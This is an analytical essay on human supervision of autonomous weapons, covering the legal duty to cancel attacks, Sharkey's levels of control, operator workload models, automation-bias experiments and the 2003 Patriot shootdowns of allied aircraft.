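If an ambulance pulls up beside a radar an hour after the commander has released the six munitions, her judgement at activation no longer covers the strike on that radar, and somebody has to stop it. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the attack is unlawful. The customary rule is slightly softer and requires each party to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend it. Neither rule settles whether the attacker must use a weapon that somebody can stop.

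### Whether the law requires a weapon that somebody can stop

On a broad reading, the duty also governs weapon design, because it would mean little if attackers could use weapons that nobody can call off. The ICRC comes closest to this view. It bases its demand for weapons that users can deactivate on this duty, though it accepts self-destruction as a fallback.

On a narrow reading, the duty applies only where stopping the attack is possible. States that defend "fire and forget" missiles rely on this reading. It also fits the American position in the expert group's talks that the law does not require human control as such. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Britain accepted the American point but said human control is essential for complying with the law. Boulanin and colleagues found no general answer in the law. They say a state's position depends on whether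 it thinks the law regulates only the effects of an attack or also requires people to make the evaluations.

Taken literally, the broad reading would outlaw artillery as well. The narrow reading would let a state escape the duty by leaving the radio receiver out of its munitions. The duty to take precautions when choosing a weapon avoids both results, because it applies before launch. If two autonomous munitions would do the job equally well and an operator can call off only one of them, the ICRC thinks the commander may have to choose that one. Nor does the ICRC accept that stopping an attack was not feasible because the weapon was too fast, if the attacker could have used a slower one. A weapon that nobody can stop may therefore be lawful, but the commander needs a good reason for using it.

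The supervisor also cannot avoid the duty by not monitoring the attack. Nothing will "become apparent" to staff who are not watching, but the ICRC holds that attackers must keep collecting and analysing information during the attack as far as feasible.

### Sharkey's five levels of control

Noel Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) distinguishes five levels of human supervision of weapons, from close to hardly any. He adapted them from research on how people supervise machinery. Sharkey is a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons.

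| Level | What happens before a strike | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
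| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable |

By the usual definition, only weapons at levels 4 and 5 are autonomous.

Sharkey rejects level 3 because experiments have found that it produces automation bias. This objection rests on a prediction about behaviour, so better training or design might weaken it. He has the same worry about level 2 if the program ranks its list, since a hurried operator may just take the target at the top. His objection to level 4 is partly legal, because a system that attacks unless someone vetoes it undermines the presumption of civilian status.

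Suppose a larger mission produces 20 proposed strikes, five of them mistaken, and the operator has time to check 12. If the mistakes are evenly spread, she catches three, and the eight proposals she never reaches contain six radars and two mistakes. If each strike needs her approval, the army loses six chances to destroy a radar. If she can only veto strikes, the munitions destroy those six radars but also hit the two mistaken targets. When she fails to respond to a single proposal because her screen freezes or she cannot decide, the attacker loses a strike under an approval rule, while a veto rule puts anyone near the target at risk.

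Requiring an operator's approval protects civilians only if the operator is willing to withhold it, and people are often reluctant to overrule a machine. An operator who approves all 20 proposals without reading them produces the same strikes as one who can only veto strikes and never does.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adopt Sharkey's levels with slight changes and propose "if-then" rules for choosing among them, rather than a fixed verdict on each. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it performs its tasks, and the "then" part sets the level of control the law requires. A rule for the radar munitions might require approval for any strike near a village but only a veto over open farmland. This is more convincing than a single verdict for every weapon, because the harm from failing to veto a strike depends on the target and the place. But if the people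 writing the rules underestimate the danger in a place, the operator will have too little control there.

### Five conditions for an override

A stop button is useful only if the supervisor has information that does not come from the weapon, enough time, the competence to judge what she sees, the authority to refuse and a working link to the weapon. Sharkey's conditions cover much of this, since he asks for full awareness of the target area, the ability to notice and react to changes, active mental participation, time to deliberate and a means of stopping the attack quickly. He does not mention training or rank, which can matter just as much.

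Suppose one of the six munitions has picked up a signal. The operator's console shows the word "radar", a position on the map and a countdown to the dive.

If everything on the console comes from the munition, the supervisor can check whether its data are consistent but not whether they are correct. If its receiver mistook an airport radar for a military one, the screen would still show "radar". She needs an independent source to check against, such as a map of known civilian transmitters or a picture from another drone. She also needs to see the target's surroundings. Sharkey imagines a man firing a rifle who looks hostile until a wider view shows a wolf attacking his goats.

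A supervisor with the map and the picture also needs time to use them. She might see a white vehicle next to the radar and zoom in to find out whether it is an ambulance. If the munition dives before the image sharpens, the evidence comes too late for her to change the outcome.

An untrained operator might have a clear image and a full minute to decide and still make the wrong decision. If nobody has told her that a mobile crane with its arm folded looks like this type of radar, she will mistake the crane for a radar. She also has to know enough law to recognise that the ambulance matters even if the radar is real. Automation can make this problem worse. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) warn that in novel conditions an operator may not understand the situation well enough to tell whether the automation is working. They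 also list loss of skill among the known drawbacks of even partial automation.

An operator who recognises the ambulance in time may still lack the practical authority to stop the strike. She may need permission to abort from a major who is on another call. Or she may have permission on paper but know that she was reprimanded for wasting munitions after her last two aborts. It makes sense to let a more junior person stop a strike than start one, since a mistaken abort usually wastes a munition, while a mistaken strike may kill the ambulance crew. Article 57(2)(b) does not reserve cancellation for senior officers.

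The link carries the munition's pictures to the supervisor and her commands back, and either direction can fail on its own. If she loses only the pictures, she can still abort strikes but cannot see which ones to abort, so in practice she must call off all of them or none. She cannot abort any strike if her commands do not get through, even if the pictures still arrive.

All five conditions have to hold at once, so small weaknesses add up. If each holds 90% of the time and they fail independently, all five hold only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. The true figure could be higher because some failures coincide. Jamming, for example, can cut off both the picture and the abort command. But those failures would cluster in the heaviest fighting, when the supervisor is most likely to need her override.

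### How many weapons one person can supervise

Time becomes scarcer when one person watches several weapons. Researchers who study teams of robots use a measure called fan-out, the number of machines that one person can handle effectively:

*machines per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1*

Neglect time is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long an operator needs to bring it back to that level. For a munition, the interaction is a check on what it is about to strike, and the neglect time is how long the operator can safely leave it between checks.

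If a check takes 40 seconds and each munition can go 600 seconds without one, each munition needs a check every 640 seconds. One person can make 16 checks in that time, and so can supervise 16 munitions (600 / 40 + 1). If each munition can go only 120 seconds without a check, one person can supervise four.

The 40-second figure is an assumption, but people take about as long over routine drone tasks. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of an interface for supervising drone fleets, timed such tasks in pilot studies and reports averages of about 38 seconds for taking manual control of a drone and 51 seconds for replanning a route. Weighing a radar against the people in the farmhouse next to it could easily take longer.

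Neglect time depends on the surroundings as well as the machine. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, illustrate this with a simple robot that drives in a straight line until it meets a tree or a rock. With more trees, the same robot needs help sooner. Similarly, an operator might leave a munition unattended for 600 seconds over empty farmland but only 120 seconds near a village. One person could then supervise all six munitions over the farmland but would need a colleague near the village.

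Fan-out describes an average workload, so it does not show whether an operator can meet the deadline for a veto. If she has 15 seconds to object, she cannot finish a 40-second check, even with only one munition to watch. A longer neglect time does not help. Either the designers have to lengthen the window, or the operator has to start checking before the munition commits to an attack.

Deadlines also cause trouble when alarms arrive together. This is likely in the radar case because the enemy may switch on all its radars when it detects the approaching raid. Suppose six munitions find targets at once and each gives the operator 60 seconds. At 40 seconds per check, she completes one, is halfway through the second when time runs out, and never looks at the other four. Checking all six would take 240 seconds, by which time some of the radars may have switched off again. One person may therefore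 be able to supervise 16 munitions on average but still be unable to check two whose alarms arrive together.

Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula for delays of this kind. The original assumes that a person attends to each machine the instant it needs her. They add waiting time to the interaction time:

*machines per person = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

Waiting time includes the time a machine spends in a queue while the operator deals with another one, and the time it waits because she has not noticed that it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell also cite earlier studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The table applies each correction separately to the munitions, with an invented waiting time of 60 seconds.

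| Assumption | Munitions per person, if each can be left for 600 seconds | If each can be left for 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 16 | 4 |
| 60 seconds of waiting | 7 | 2 |
| No waiting, but the operator is busy at most 70% of the time | 11 | 2 |

Cummings and Mitchell measured real delays by having 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy enemy air defences, much like the radar case. The software had four versions, each used by three people. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, which is Sharkey's level 4.

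With the delays included, the estimated number of aircraft that one person could handle fell by 36% with the veto version of the software, which did best, and by up to 67% with the other versions. Operators' failure to notice problems caused 63% of the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. The operators who struggled most had software that predicted busy periods and suggested how to avoid them. They spent so long perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft.

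Twelve people are too few to support precise percentages. None of them had flown drones operationally, and the simulation ran several times faster than a real mission. Cummings and Mitchell measured delays in managing the mission, not how often people would have vetoed an unlawful strike. But the experiment does give a reason to doubt that automating the firing frees the operator to supervise well, since she can still miss the moment when she is needed.

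*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) finds that the two most common fan-out models both overestimate how many robots a person can handle. It distinguishes how long a robot can operate alone from how long the person thinks it can. The larger the difference, the further the team falls below its potential. An operator who distrusts a reliable munition wastes time on needless checks. One who trusts it too much may think she has enough time because she has stopped checking. Planners who judge workload by how busy operators look would then assign her even more munitions.

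### When there is no time to ask

Missile defence provides the best military argument for letting a weapon fire without waiting for approval. A ship that detects a missile 20 km away has 67 seconds before impact if the missile flies at 300 metres per second, and 22 seconds if it flies at 900. After a 40-second check, the crew would have 27 seconds left to stop the slower missile, and the faster one would already have hit them. Active protection systems, which shoot down rockets fired at tanks, may have about a second to respond.

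Sharkey's objection to the veto is much weaker here. The crew may die if an operator's hesitation keeps the gun from firing, and the gun's usual target is a missile with nobody inside. The main danger is that the gun will misidentify an aircraft as a missile. An operator cannot check each shot, so her override works best on the whole system, before the shooting starts. For example, she can switch off the automatic mode when an airliner approaches and switch it on again afterwards.

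The duty to cancel or suspend an attack may also have a different legal source at sea. Quéguiner, in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, notes that Article 57(4) requires only "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. He adds that customary law contains more detailed duties, so a ship's captain is still bound by them far from land.

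The missile-defence argument does not automatically apply to the radar munitions. A ship has to respond before an incoming missile hits it, whereas the designers of a loitering munition chose how soon it dives after finding a radar. They could make it circle for another minute while the operator looks, although the radar's crew may use that time to switch it off and drive away. Olsen and Goodrich describe the same trade-off in their robots, which need attention less often if they move more slowly but may then take longer to do the job. A commander who accepts a 15-second window to catch more radars has given up some of her ability to override the weapon for a military benefit, and she should have to justify that choice when she plans the attack.

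### When the link fails

Olsen and Goodrich compare communication delay to neglect by the operator. A munition that has been out of contact for ten minutes is much like one whose operator has looked away for ten minutes, except that the operator cannot restore contact by looking back. An enemy who jams the link to all six munitions immediately turns a veto system into Sharkey's level 5, however many operators are on duty.

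In the war in Ukraine, both armies routinely jam the radio links of small attack drones. Both have responded with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. They have also used terminal guidance, software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight towards a target the operator has already picked on the screen.

With a cable, the operator can override the drone until the cable breaks. With terminal guidance, she loses that ability for a short time. If a drone flying at 25 metres per second loses its link 500 metres from a tank, she cannot call it back during the last 20 seconds. Locking on in this way does not make the drone autonomous under the ICRC's definition, and the operator has just seen this particular tank, so her position is close to that of a gunner whose shell is in the air. The case changes if the software loses the tank behind a house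 and then attacks the next similar vehicle it detects, because the drone has then selected a target itself and nobody can stop it.

Weapons that search for their own targets can be out of contact for far longer. Jensen cites the Harpy NG, an Israeli loitering munition that attacks radars and can stay in the air for up to nine hours. He also quotes Shelby Smith, who suggests that limits on where such munitions can go may provide some control without human monitoring. Limits can replace some supervision, but the commander then has to set them as though nobody will be watching. If a relevant change happens every 20 hours on average, the invented rate used earlier for the radar mission, there is a 36% chance of at least one in nine hours.

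The safest response to a lost link is for the munition to stop searching for targets. A designer can arrange this by making it strike only while it keeps receiving a signal from the operator, instead of attacking by default when no signal arrives. The military objection is that an enemy could then defeat the weapon with just a jammer.

A compromise is to give each munition a second, narrower set of limits that takes effect when contact ends. In the radar case, the munition might continue for ten minutes over the part of the area with no villages or main road, then destroy itself. At the same invented rate, the chance of a relevant change in the whole area during those ten minutes is about 0.8%. The enemy could still protect a radar by parking it in a village and jamming the link, but it could not disable all six munitions by jamming alone.

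## Why people over-trust automated advice: the experiments

An operator may have a working link, a clear picture and a full minute to decide, yet still let a munition attack an airport's radar because her console labels it "military radar" and she checks no further. This is automation bias, because she has relied on the label instead of her own search and assessment.

The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong prompt, as the operator does with the airport radar. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. If the munition's software has no category for ambulances, the console will show nothing about an ambulance parked beside a real radar, and an operator who takes the lack of a warning as clearance will miss the ambulance.

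### Telling bias from sensible reliance

| | The machine is right | The machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person goes along with it | Justified reliance, or luck | Error of commission or omission |
| The person goes against it | Rejection of good advice | Successful override |

The table includes luck because someone who never looks at the evidence has not justified her reliance on the machine, even if it turns out to be right. Psychologists use "complacency" to mean watching an automated system too little. An operator who ignores the raw pictures for 20 minutes is complacent even if nothing goes wrong. Complacency concerns her attention, and it often leads to automation bias, which concerns her decisions. Rejecting good advice is the opposite failing, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

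When a person and a machine disagree about a yes-or-no question, such as whether a vehicle is a radar, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the person is right with probability *p* and the machine with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that the machine is the one that is right is then

*q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)]

This exceeds one half whenever *q* is larger than *p*. Someone who only wants to be right as often as possible should therefore defer to a machine that is more accurate than she is.

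The alarms from the hypothetical radar detector described earlier were correct 49% of the time in a busy area and 96% of the time in a quiet one. Suppose the operator's own identifications are right 80% of the time, and she thinks that a vehicle the detector has flagged is not a radar. The chance that it is a radar is then 19% in the busy area and 86% in the quiet one. Deferring to the detector would therefore be a bad mistake in the busy area but reasonable in the quiet one.

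To demonstrate bias, an experimenter has to show that people followed a machine when the evidence in front of them, weighted by each source's reliability, pointed the other way, or that they skipped an easy check that was likely to find an error. Counting how often people follow the machine is not enough. It also helps to present the same advice as coming from a human. If people follow both advisers equally often, they may be too easily led, but automation has little to do with it.

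The law is stricter than this test, because the duty to verify a target applies even when the machine is more likely to be right. Someone approving strikes can therefore break the law by relying on a machine in a way that would be sensible for someone sorting photographs.

### Students with correct instruments in front of them

The cleanest evidence of bias comes from Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), which compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

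Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick and respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and recommended the wrong response to six others. The researchers had told its users that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

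| Average per participant | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | None given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The correct information was on the screen throughout, and the participants knew which source to believe if the two conflicted, so following the aid in those cases was bias. The performance of the students without the aid also shows that the missed events were easy enough to notice.

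Some accounts make the result sound worse than it was. In Skitka's breakdown of 39 participants, one followed none of the six wrong instructions and nine followed all six. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, wrote in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that 39 of 40 participants almost always followed the incorrect directives. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the difference between the groups should set off alarm bells about cockpit design, although the students with the aid did better over all 100 events than those without it.

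Compared with people who had no aid, its users responded correctly to about 11 more of the 88 events on which it worked and about 6 fewer of the 12 on which it failed. At those rates, an aid that failed on more than about one event in five would have been worse than no aid. This assumes that people would not have become more careful as failures became more frequent, though they probably would have. The calculation also treats all errors as equal. If the 11 gains were radars destroyed a little sooner and the 6 losses were strikes on civilian vehicles, the aid would not be an improvement.

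Users of the aid estimated its reliability at about 82%, although it was right about 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in the instructions it gave. They followed it anyway, so an operator who says that she does not fully trust a system may still behave as if she does.

Skitka replicated the basic finding with 144 other students, some working alone and some in pairs. On average, they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Having a second crew member made no significant difference. If two people each missed 31% of the events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do, which may partly explain why the pairs did worse than this, but real crews have other work too.

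The same experiment tried three ways of making people check. Displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction had no effect, and telling participants that they must verify had no significant effect. Explaining the two errors to participants beforehand cut the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but did not reduce the number of events they missed.

In a third study, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine flying an aircraft with one failing engine. The computer identified one engine as failing, the gauges pointed to the other, and each question stated how often each source was right. On the whole the students chose the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable they showed no significant preference for the computer. Because the students did not discount the other evidence when it was shown to them, Skitka concluded that people make errors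 of commission because they do not look at it. This was only a written exercise, and individual students did lean towards one source or the other. But the conclusion is useful because it places the problem in the search for evidence, and an operator with 15 seconds left has hardly any time to search.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

Military versions of these experiments have mostly tested recognition. Cummings studied a decision aid for the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight, and found a potential for automation bias in a test of a simple prototype. In the largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy.

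Each person first did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. After answering, participants received advice in most rounds and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

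People changed their answers 23% of the time. Half the advice would have agreed with them, so they probably switched in somewhat under half of the disagreements. Among people who received AI advice, the predicted rate of switching was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident.

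The curve shows how willing people were to follow the advice, not whether they followed it too much, because it also counts people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, when guessing would have given 2.5, and it is sensible for people who can hardly do a task to listen to a well-tested adviser.

When the adviser had been thoroughly tested and trained, people changed their answers most often on the advice of a human analyst. They followed the algorithm more often only when the adviser was still being tested. Some of the apparent deference to machines is therefore a general tendency to defer to advice.

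In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of these trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. In the trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The gap may be larger still, because wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and the cadets probably started out right more often. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, while the description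 made almost no difference to the matched public.

This is the best available evidence that future officers may be less prone to the bias than other people their age, but the reason is unclear. Kahn and colleagues point to military and AI training, but the cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public. The adjustment for practice scores makes skill a less likely explanation, although five rounds are a crude measure of it. The difference could also arise because the cadets were volunteers, or because the two surveys were three years apart and ChatGPT was released in between. A person's background in AI, which was important in the first study, made no significant difference to whether they followed wrong advice in the second.

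Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected good advice in 44.4% of trials, about as often as the public did (45.1%). These figures probably exaggerate the problem. They appear to include every trial in which the advice was right and the participant did not switch, even if the first answer was already right and there was nothing to correct. With AI advice in four of the nine conditions, 236 cadets completing five easier rounds each should produce about 524 trials. The analysis covers 516, so it does not seem to exclude trials in which the cadet and the algorithm agreed.

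Rejecting good advice can also kill people. If software correctly labels an aircraft as civilian and the crew doesn't believe it, more scepticism makes things worse. Kahn and colleagues say this happened when an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

### Random advice on simulated killings

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. Participants then saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol on each image that marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One image then came back without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

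The robot described itself as fallible, but its advice was worse than that suggests, because it contradicted participants at random in half of the 12 trials. The first experiment used 135 students, and the second used 423 American adults online.

| When the robot contradicted the participant | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision their first answer implied about firing | 61.9% | 66.7% |
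| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after it | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After hearing the robot's advice, the online group did worse than chance. It made little difference whether the robot was a life-size humanoid in the room or a projection. In the online experiment, people still changed their minds 65.1% of the time when the advice came from a plain machine through a text box.

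Holbrook's results are weaker evidence of bias than Skitka's, even though the figures are more dramatic. Skitka's students could have checked the gauges, but Holbrook's participants had no way to check their answers because the symbol had disappeared. On average, they were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and those who changed their answers had been less confident (49%) than those who kept them (66%). Online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. If they believed that it was right 80% of the time and that they were right 55% of the time, changing their answers was the right choice given those beliefs. Their mistake was to rate the robot so highly when they had seen no evidence of its skill.

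Holbrook and colleagues did not include a human adviser, so the experiment cannot show that people would have resisted a confident human stranger any better. Participants were less willing to abandon a first answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy", so random advice was more likely to dissuade them from a strike than to persuade them into one. That is somewhat reassuring, though in this exercise sparing an enemy also led to civilian deaths.

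The researchers suggest that people might defer less if they had to deliberate before seeing the machine's recommendation. However, their participants committed to an answer before the robot gave its recommendation, and most still deferred to it. An operator who sees the label "radar" before the picture cannot form even an initial judgement independently.

### Why people go along with the machine

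The simplest explanation is that checking takes effort and the machine lets people avoid it. Skitka's scenario study supports this, because people weighed the evidence well when they did not have to find it themselves. But the students with the flight aid found the work just as hard as those without it. They were also no better with the joystick, so if they saved any effort, they did not put it into the rest of the task.

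Another explanation is that people treat the machine as an authority. Cummings worries about this particularly with weapons, where she thinks a computer interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from killing. She draws an analogy with Stanley Milgram's experiments, which did not test weapon interfaces but found that far more people agreed to give what they thought were electric shocks when the victim was out of sight. Holbrook's participants deferred to the robot more often when they thought it was intelligent, which looks more like trust in its competence than obedience.

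People may also defer to machines on facts but not on morals. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of human and robot advisers on ethical decisions in the military, participants often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong. None of those with the robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. Such statements should be treated with caution, because Skitka's students also expressed doubts about their aid. A legal conclusion can also look like a fact to an officer. If her console shows "military objective" above a hotel, she may treat the label as a sensor reading.

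Shared responsibility may also play a part. Students who felt that the flight aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds. Cummings suggests that people tend to try less hard when working with a computer, as they do when working in a group. If so, making people answer for their decisions should help, but the experiments conflict. Cummings cites a 2000 experiment in which participants who had to justify their performance in a flight simulation made fewer errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on professional pilots. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

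The pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An operator may therefore honestly tell an inquiry after a strike that she saw confirmation of a target when she had only the machine's label.

Workload may also lead people to over-trust automated advice. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues used a simulated missile-planning task to examine their main hypothesis, that people under time pressure cope by relying more on automation. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to follow the algorithm in the harder rounds. This effect is modest, and it is partly reasonable because some of the harder pictures hid a feature that people needed to identify the aircraft.

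The last explanation may describe the hardest problem to fix, because the problem gets worse as machines get better. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. In the quiet area, where 96% of the invented detector's alarms are correct, an operator has a 44% chance of seeing 20 correct alarms in a row. She learns from such a run that checking is a waste of time. If her unit then moves to the busy area, where about half of the alarms are false, she will bring the habit of not checking with her. If a mistaken strike leaves only wreckage and nobody inspects it, she may not learn of the mistake.

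*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) found in three experiments that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the AI's help was removed. In one experiment, the errors did not decline during the unassisted phase, and the bias spread to ambiguous cases. An officer who trained with a faulty detector might therefore be a poor independent check on it.

These explanations can all be true at once, but Alberdi (2009) warns that the term "over-reliance" can hide how different they are. The term encourages people to prescribe training or new procedures, which do not address every cause.

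### From the laboratory to the weapon

| Experiment | Participants | How often the advice was right | Could they check it? | Was there a human adviser for comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | 80 students | 88 of 100 events | Yes | No |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | About half the time | In the easier rounds | Yes |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 young adults | About half the time | In the easier rounds | Yes |
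| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 students and 423 online adults | Unrelated to the truth | No | No |

None of these experiments tests legal judgement about a live autonomous weapon. The participants identified aircraft, remembered symbols or watched gauges. Every question had a right answer, and nobody had to decide whether six expected deaths were excessive. The researchers did not set out to recruit serving officers or military lawyers. The advice came from a script or a random sequence, whereas a current AI model could have given fluent, plausible reasons for a wrong answer.

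Experiments with advice that is right half the time show that people can be led astray, but they reveal little about how much harm a good system would do. No army would knowingly buy a detector that performed no better than chance. If a detector is right 96% of the time, relying on it is usually harmless, and the danger is in the few cases it gets wrong. Skitka's experiment is closer to that situation and is the only one in the table that tested errors of omission. Those errors may matter most for a supervisor, whose job includes noticing things the software was never built to find, such as an ambulance.

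Nobody in these studies could be killed or prosecuted, and real stakes might make people trust automated advice more or less. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became warier of algorithms as the stakes rose. Holbrook and colleagues suspect that stressful situations would make people trust machines more.

Participants in the experiments also mostly had to do something to follow bad advice, such as press a button or change an answer. A person supervising a weapon that fires unless she vetoes it can follow bad advice by doing nothing. This could make the bias worse in practice than in the laboratory, although none of the four experiments tested whether it does.

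In a closer test, officers and legal advisers would supervise simulated munitions that recognise radars correctly but propose a few strikes that are plainly unlawful because of who is standing nearby. A second group would see the same pictures without the machine's labels. The unlawful strikes would have to be rare, as one hopes they are in service, which would make the experiment expensive. If one strike in 50 were unlawful, an officer who judged 200 would see only four that she should stop.

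## Over-trust in systems already used, and what reduces it

Inquiries into real shootings can show whether trained crews with live missiles behave like the participants in those experiments, but they are harder to interpret because several things had usually gone wrong at once. One of the best-documented cases is the US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system, which shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew.

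A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and launchers. Its computer tracks objects in the air and classifies them, partly by how they fly. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a US Army psychologist who has worked on such systems for more than 35 years, describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon.

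### Two aircraft mistaken for missiles

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, describes the Patriot crew's decision to fire. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and a symbol on the crew's radar showed a missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

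The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew's training had focused on generic threats rather than on the missiles Iraq had or how to recognise a false alarm. The RAF's board of inquiry thought if the crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have lost its "missile" label because its flight path was changing.

After this shooting, commanders wanted what Hawley calls a "second look" before Patriot fired at anything. They put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, so it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. By Hawley's account, the officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He only meant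 to prepare for a possible launch, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor, which uses its own seeker for the last part of its flight, found no missile and hit an American F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

US Central Command published a different version, which The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes. In it, a battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, so did a second battery. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

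The two accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. If Hawley is right, the safeguard failed because making a launcher ready now also fired it, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. If Central Command is right, the crews treated matching reports from two batteries as proof. Both batteries were using the same kind of radar and software, so the second report was much weaker confirmation than a report from a pilot who could see the jet.

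### How much of this was over-trust

The RAF's board listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, and most of them were not over-trust.

| Fault | What the Tornado inquiry found | Could a more sceptical crew have made up for it? |
|---|---|---|
| IFF equipment | The Tornado's IFF had a fault its crew did not know about, and the battery lacked one set of codes | Partly, by not reading silence as a sign of an enemy |
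| Classification rules | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so a descending Tornado fitted them | Partly, if somebody had told the crew how broad they were |
| Communications | The battery's own equipment was still on its way from the United States | No, because the crew could not see the wider air picture |
| Flight routes | Planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries | No |
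| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system | Yes, since this is the over-trust itself |

A working IFF transponder would have saved the Tornado however much the crew trusted their computer. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command officials attributed the misidentification to the faulty transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

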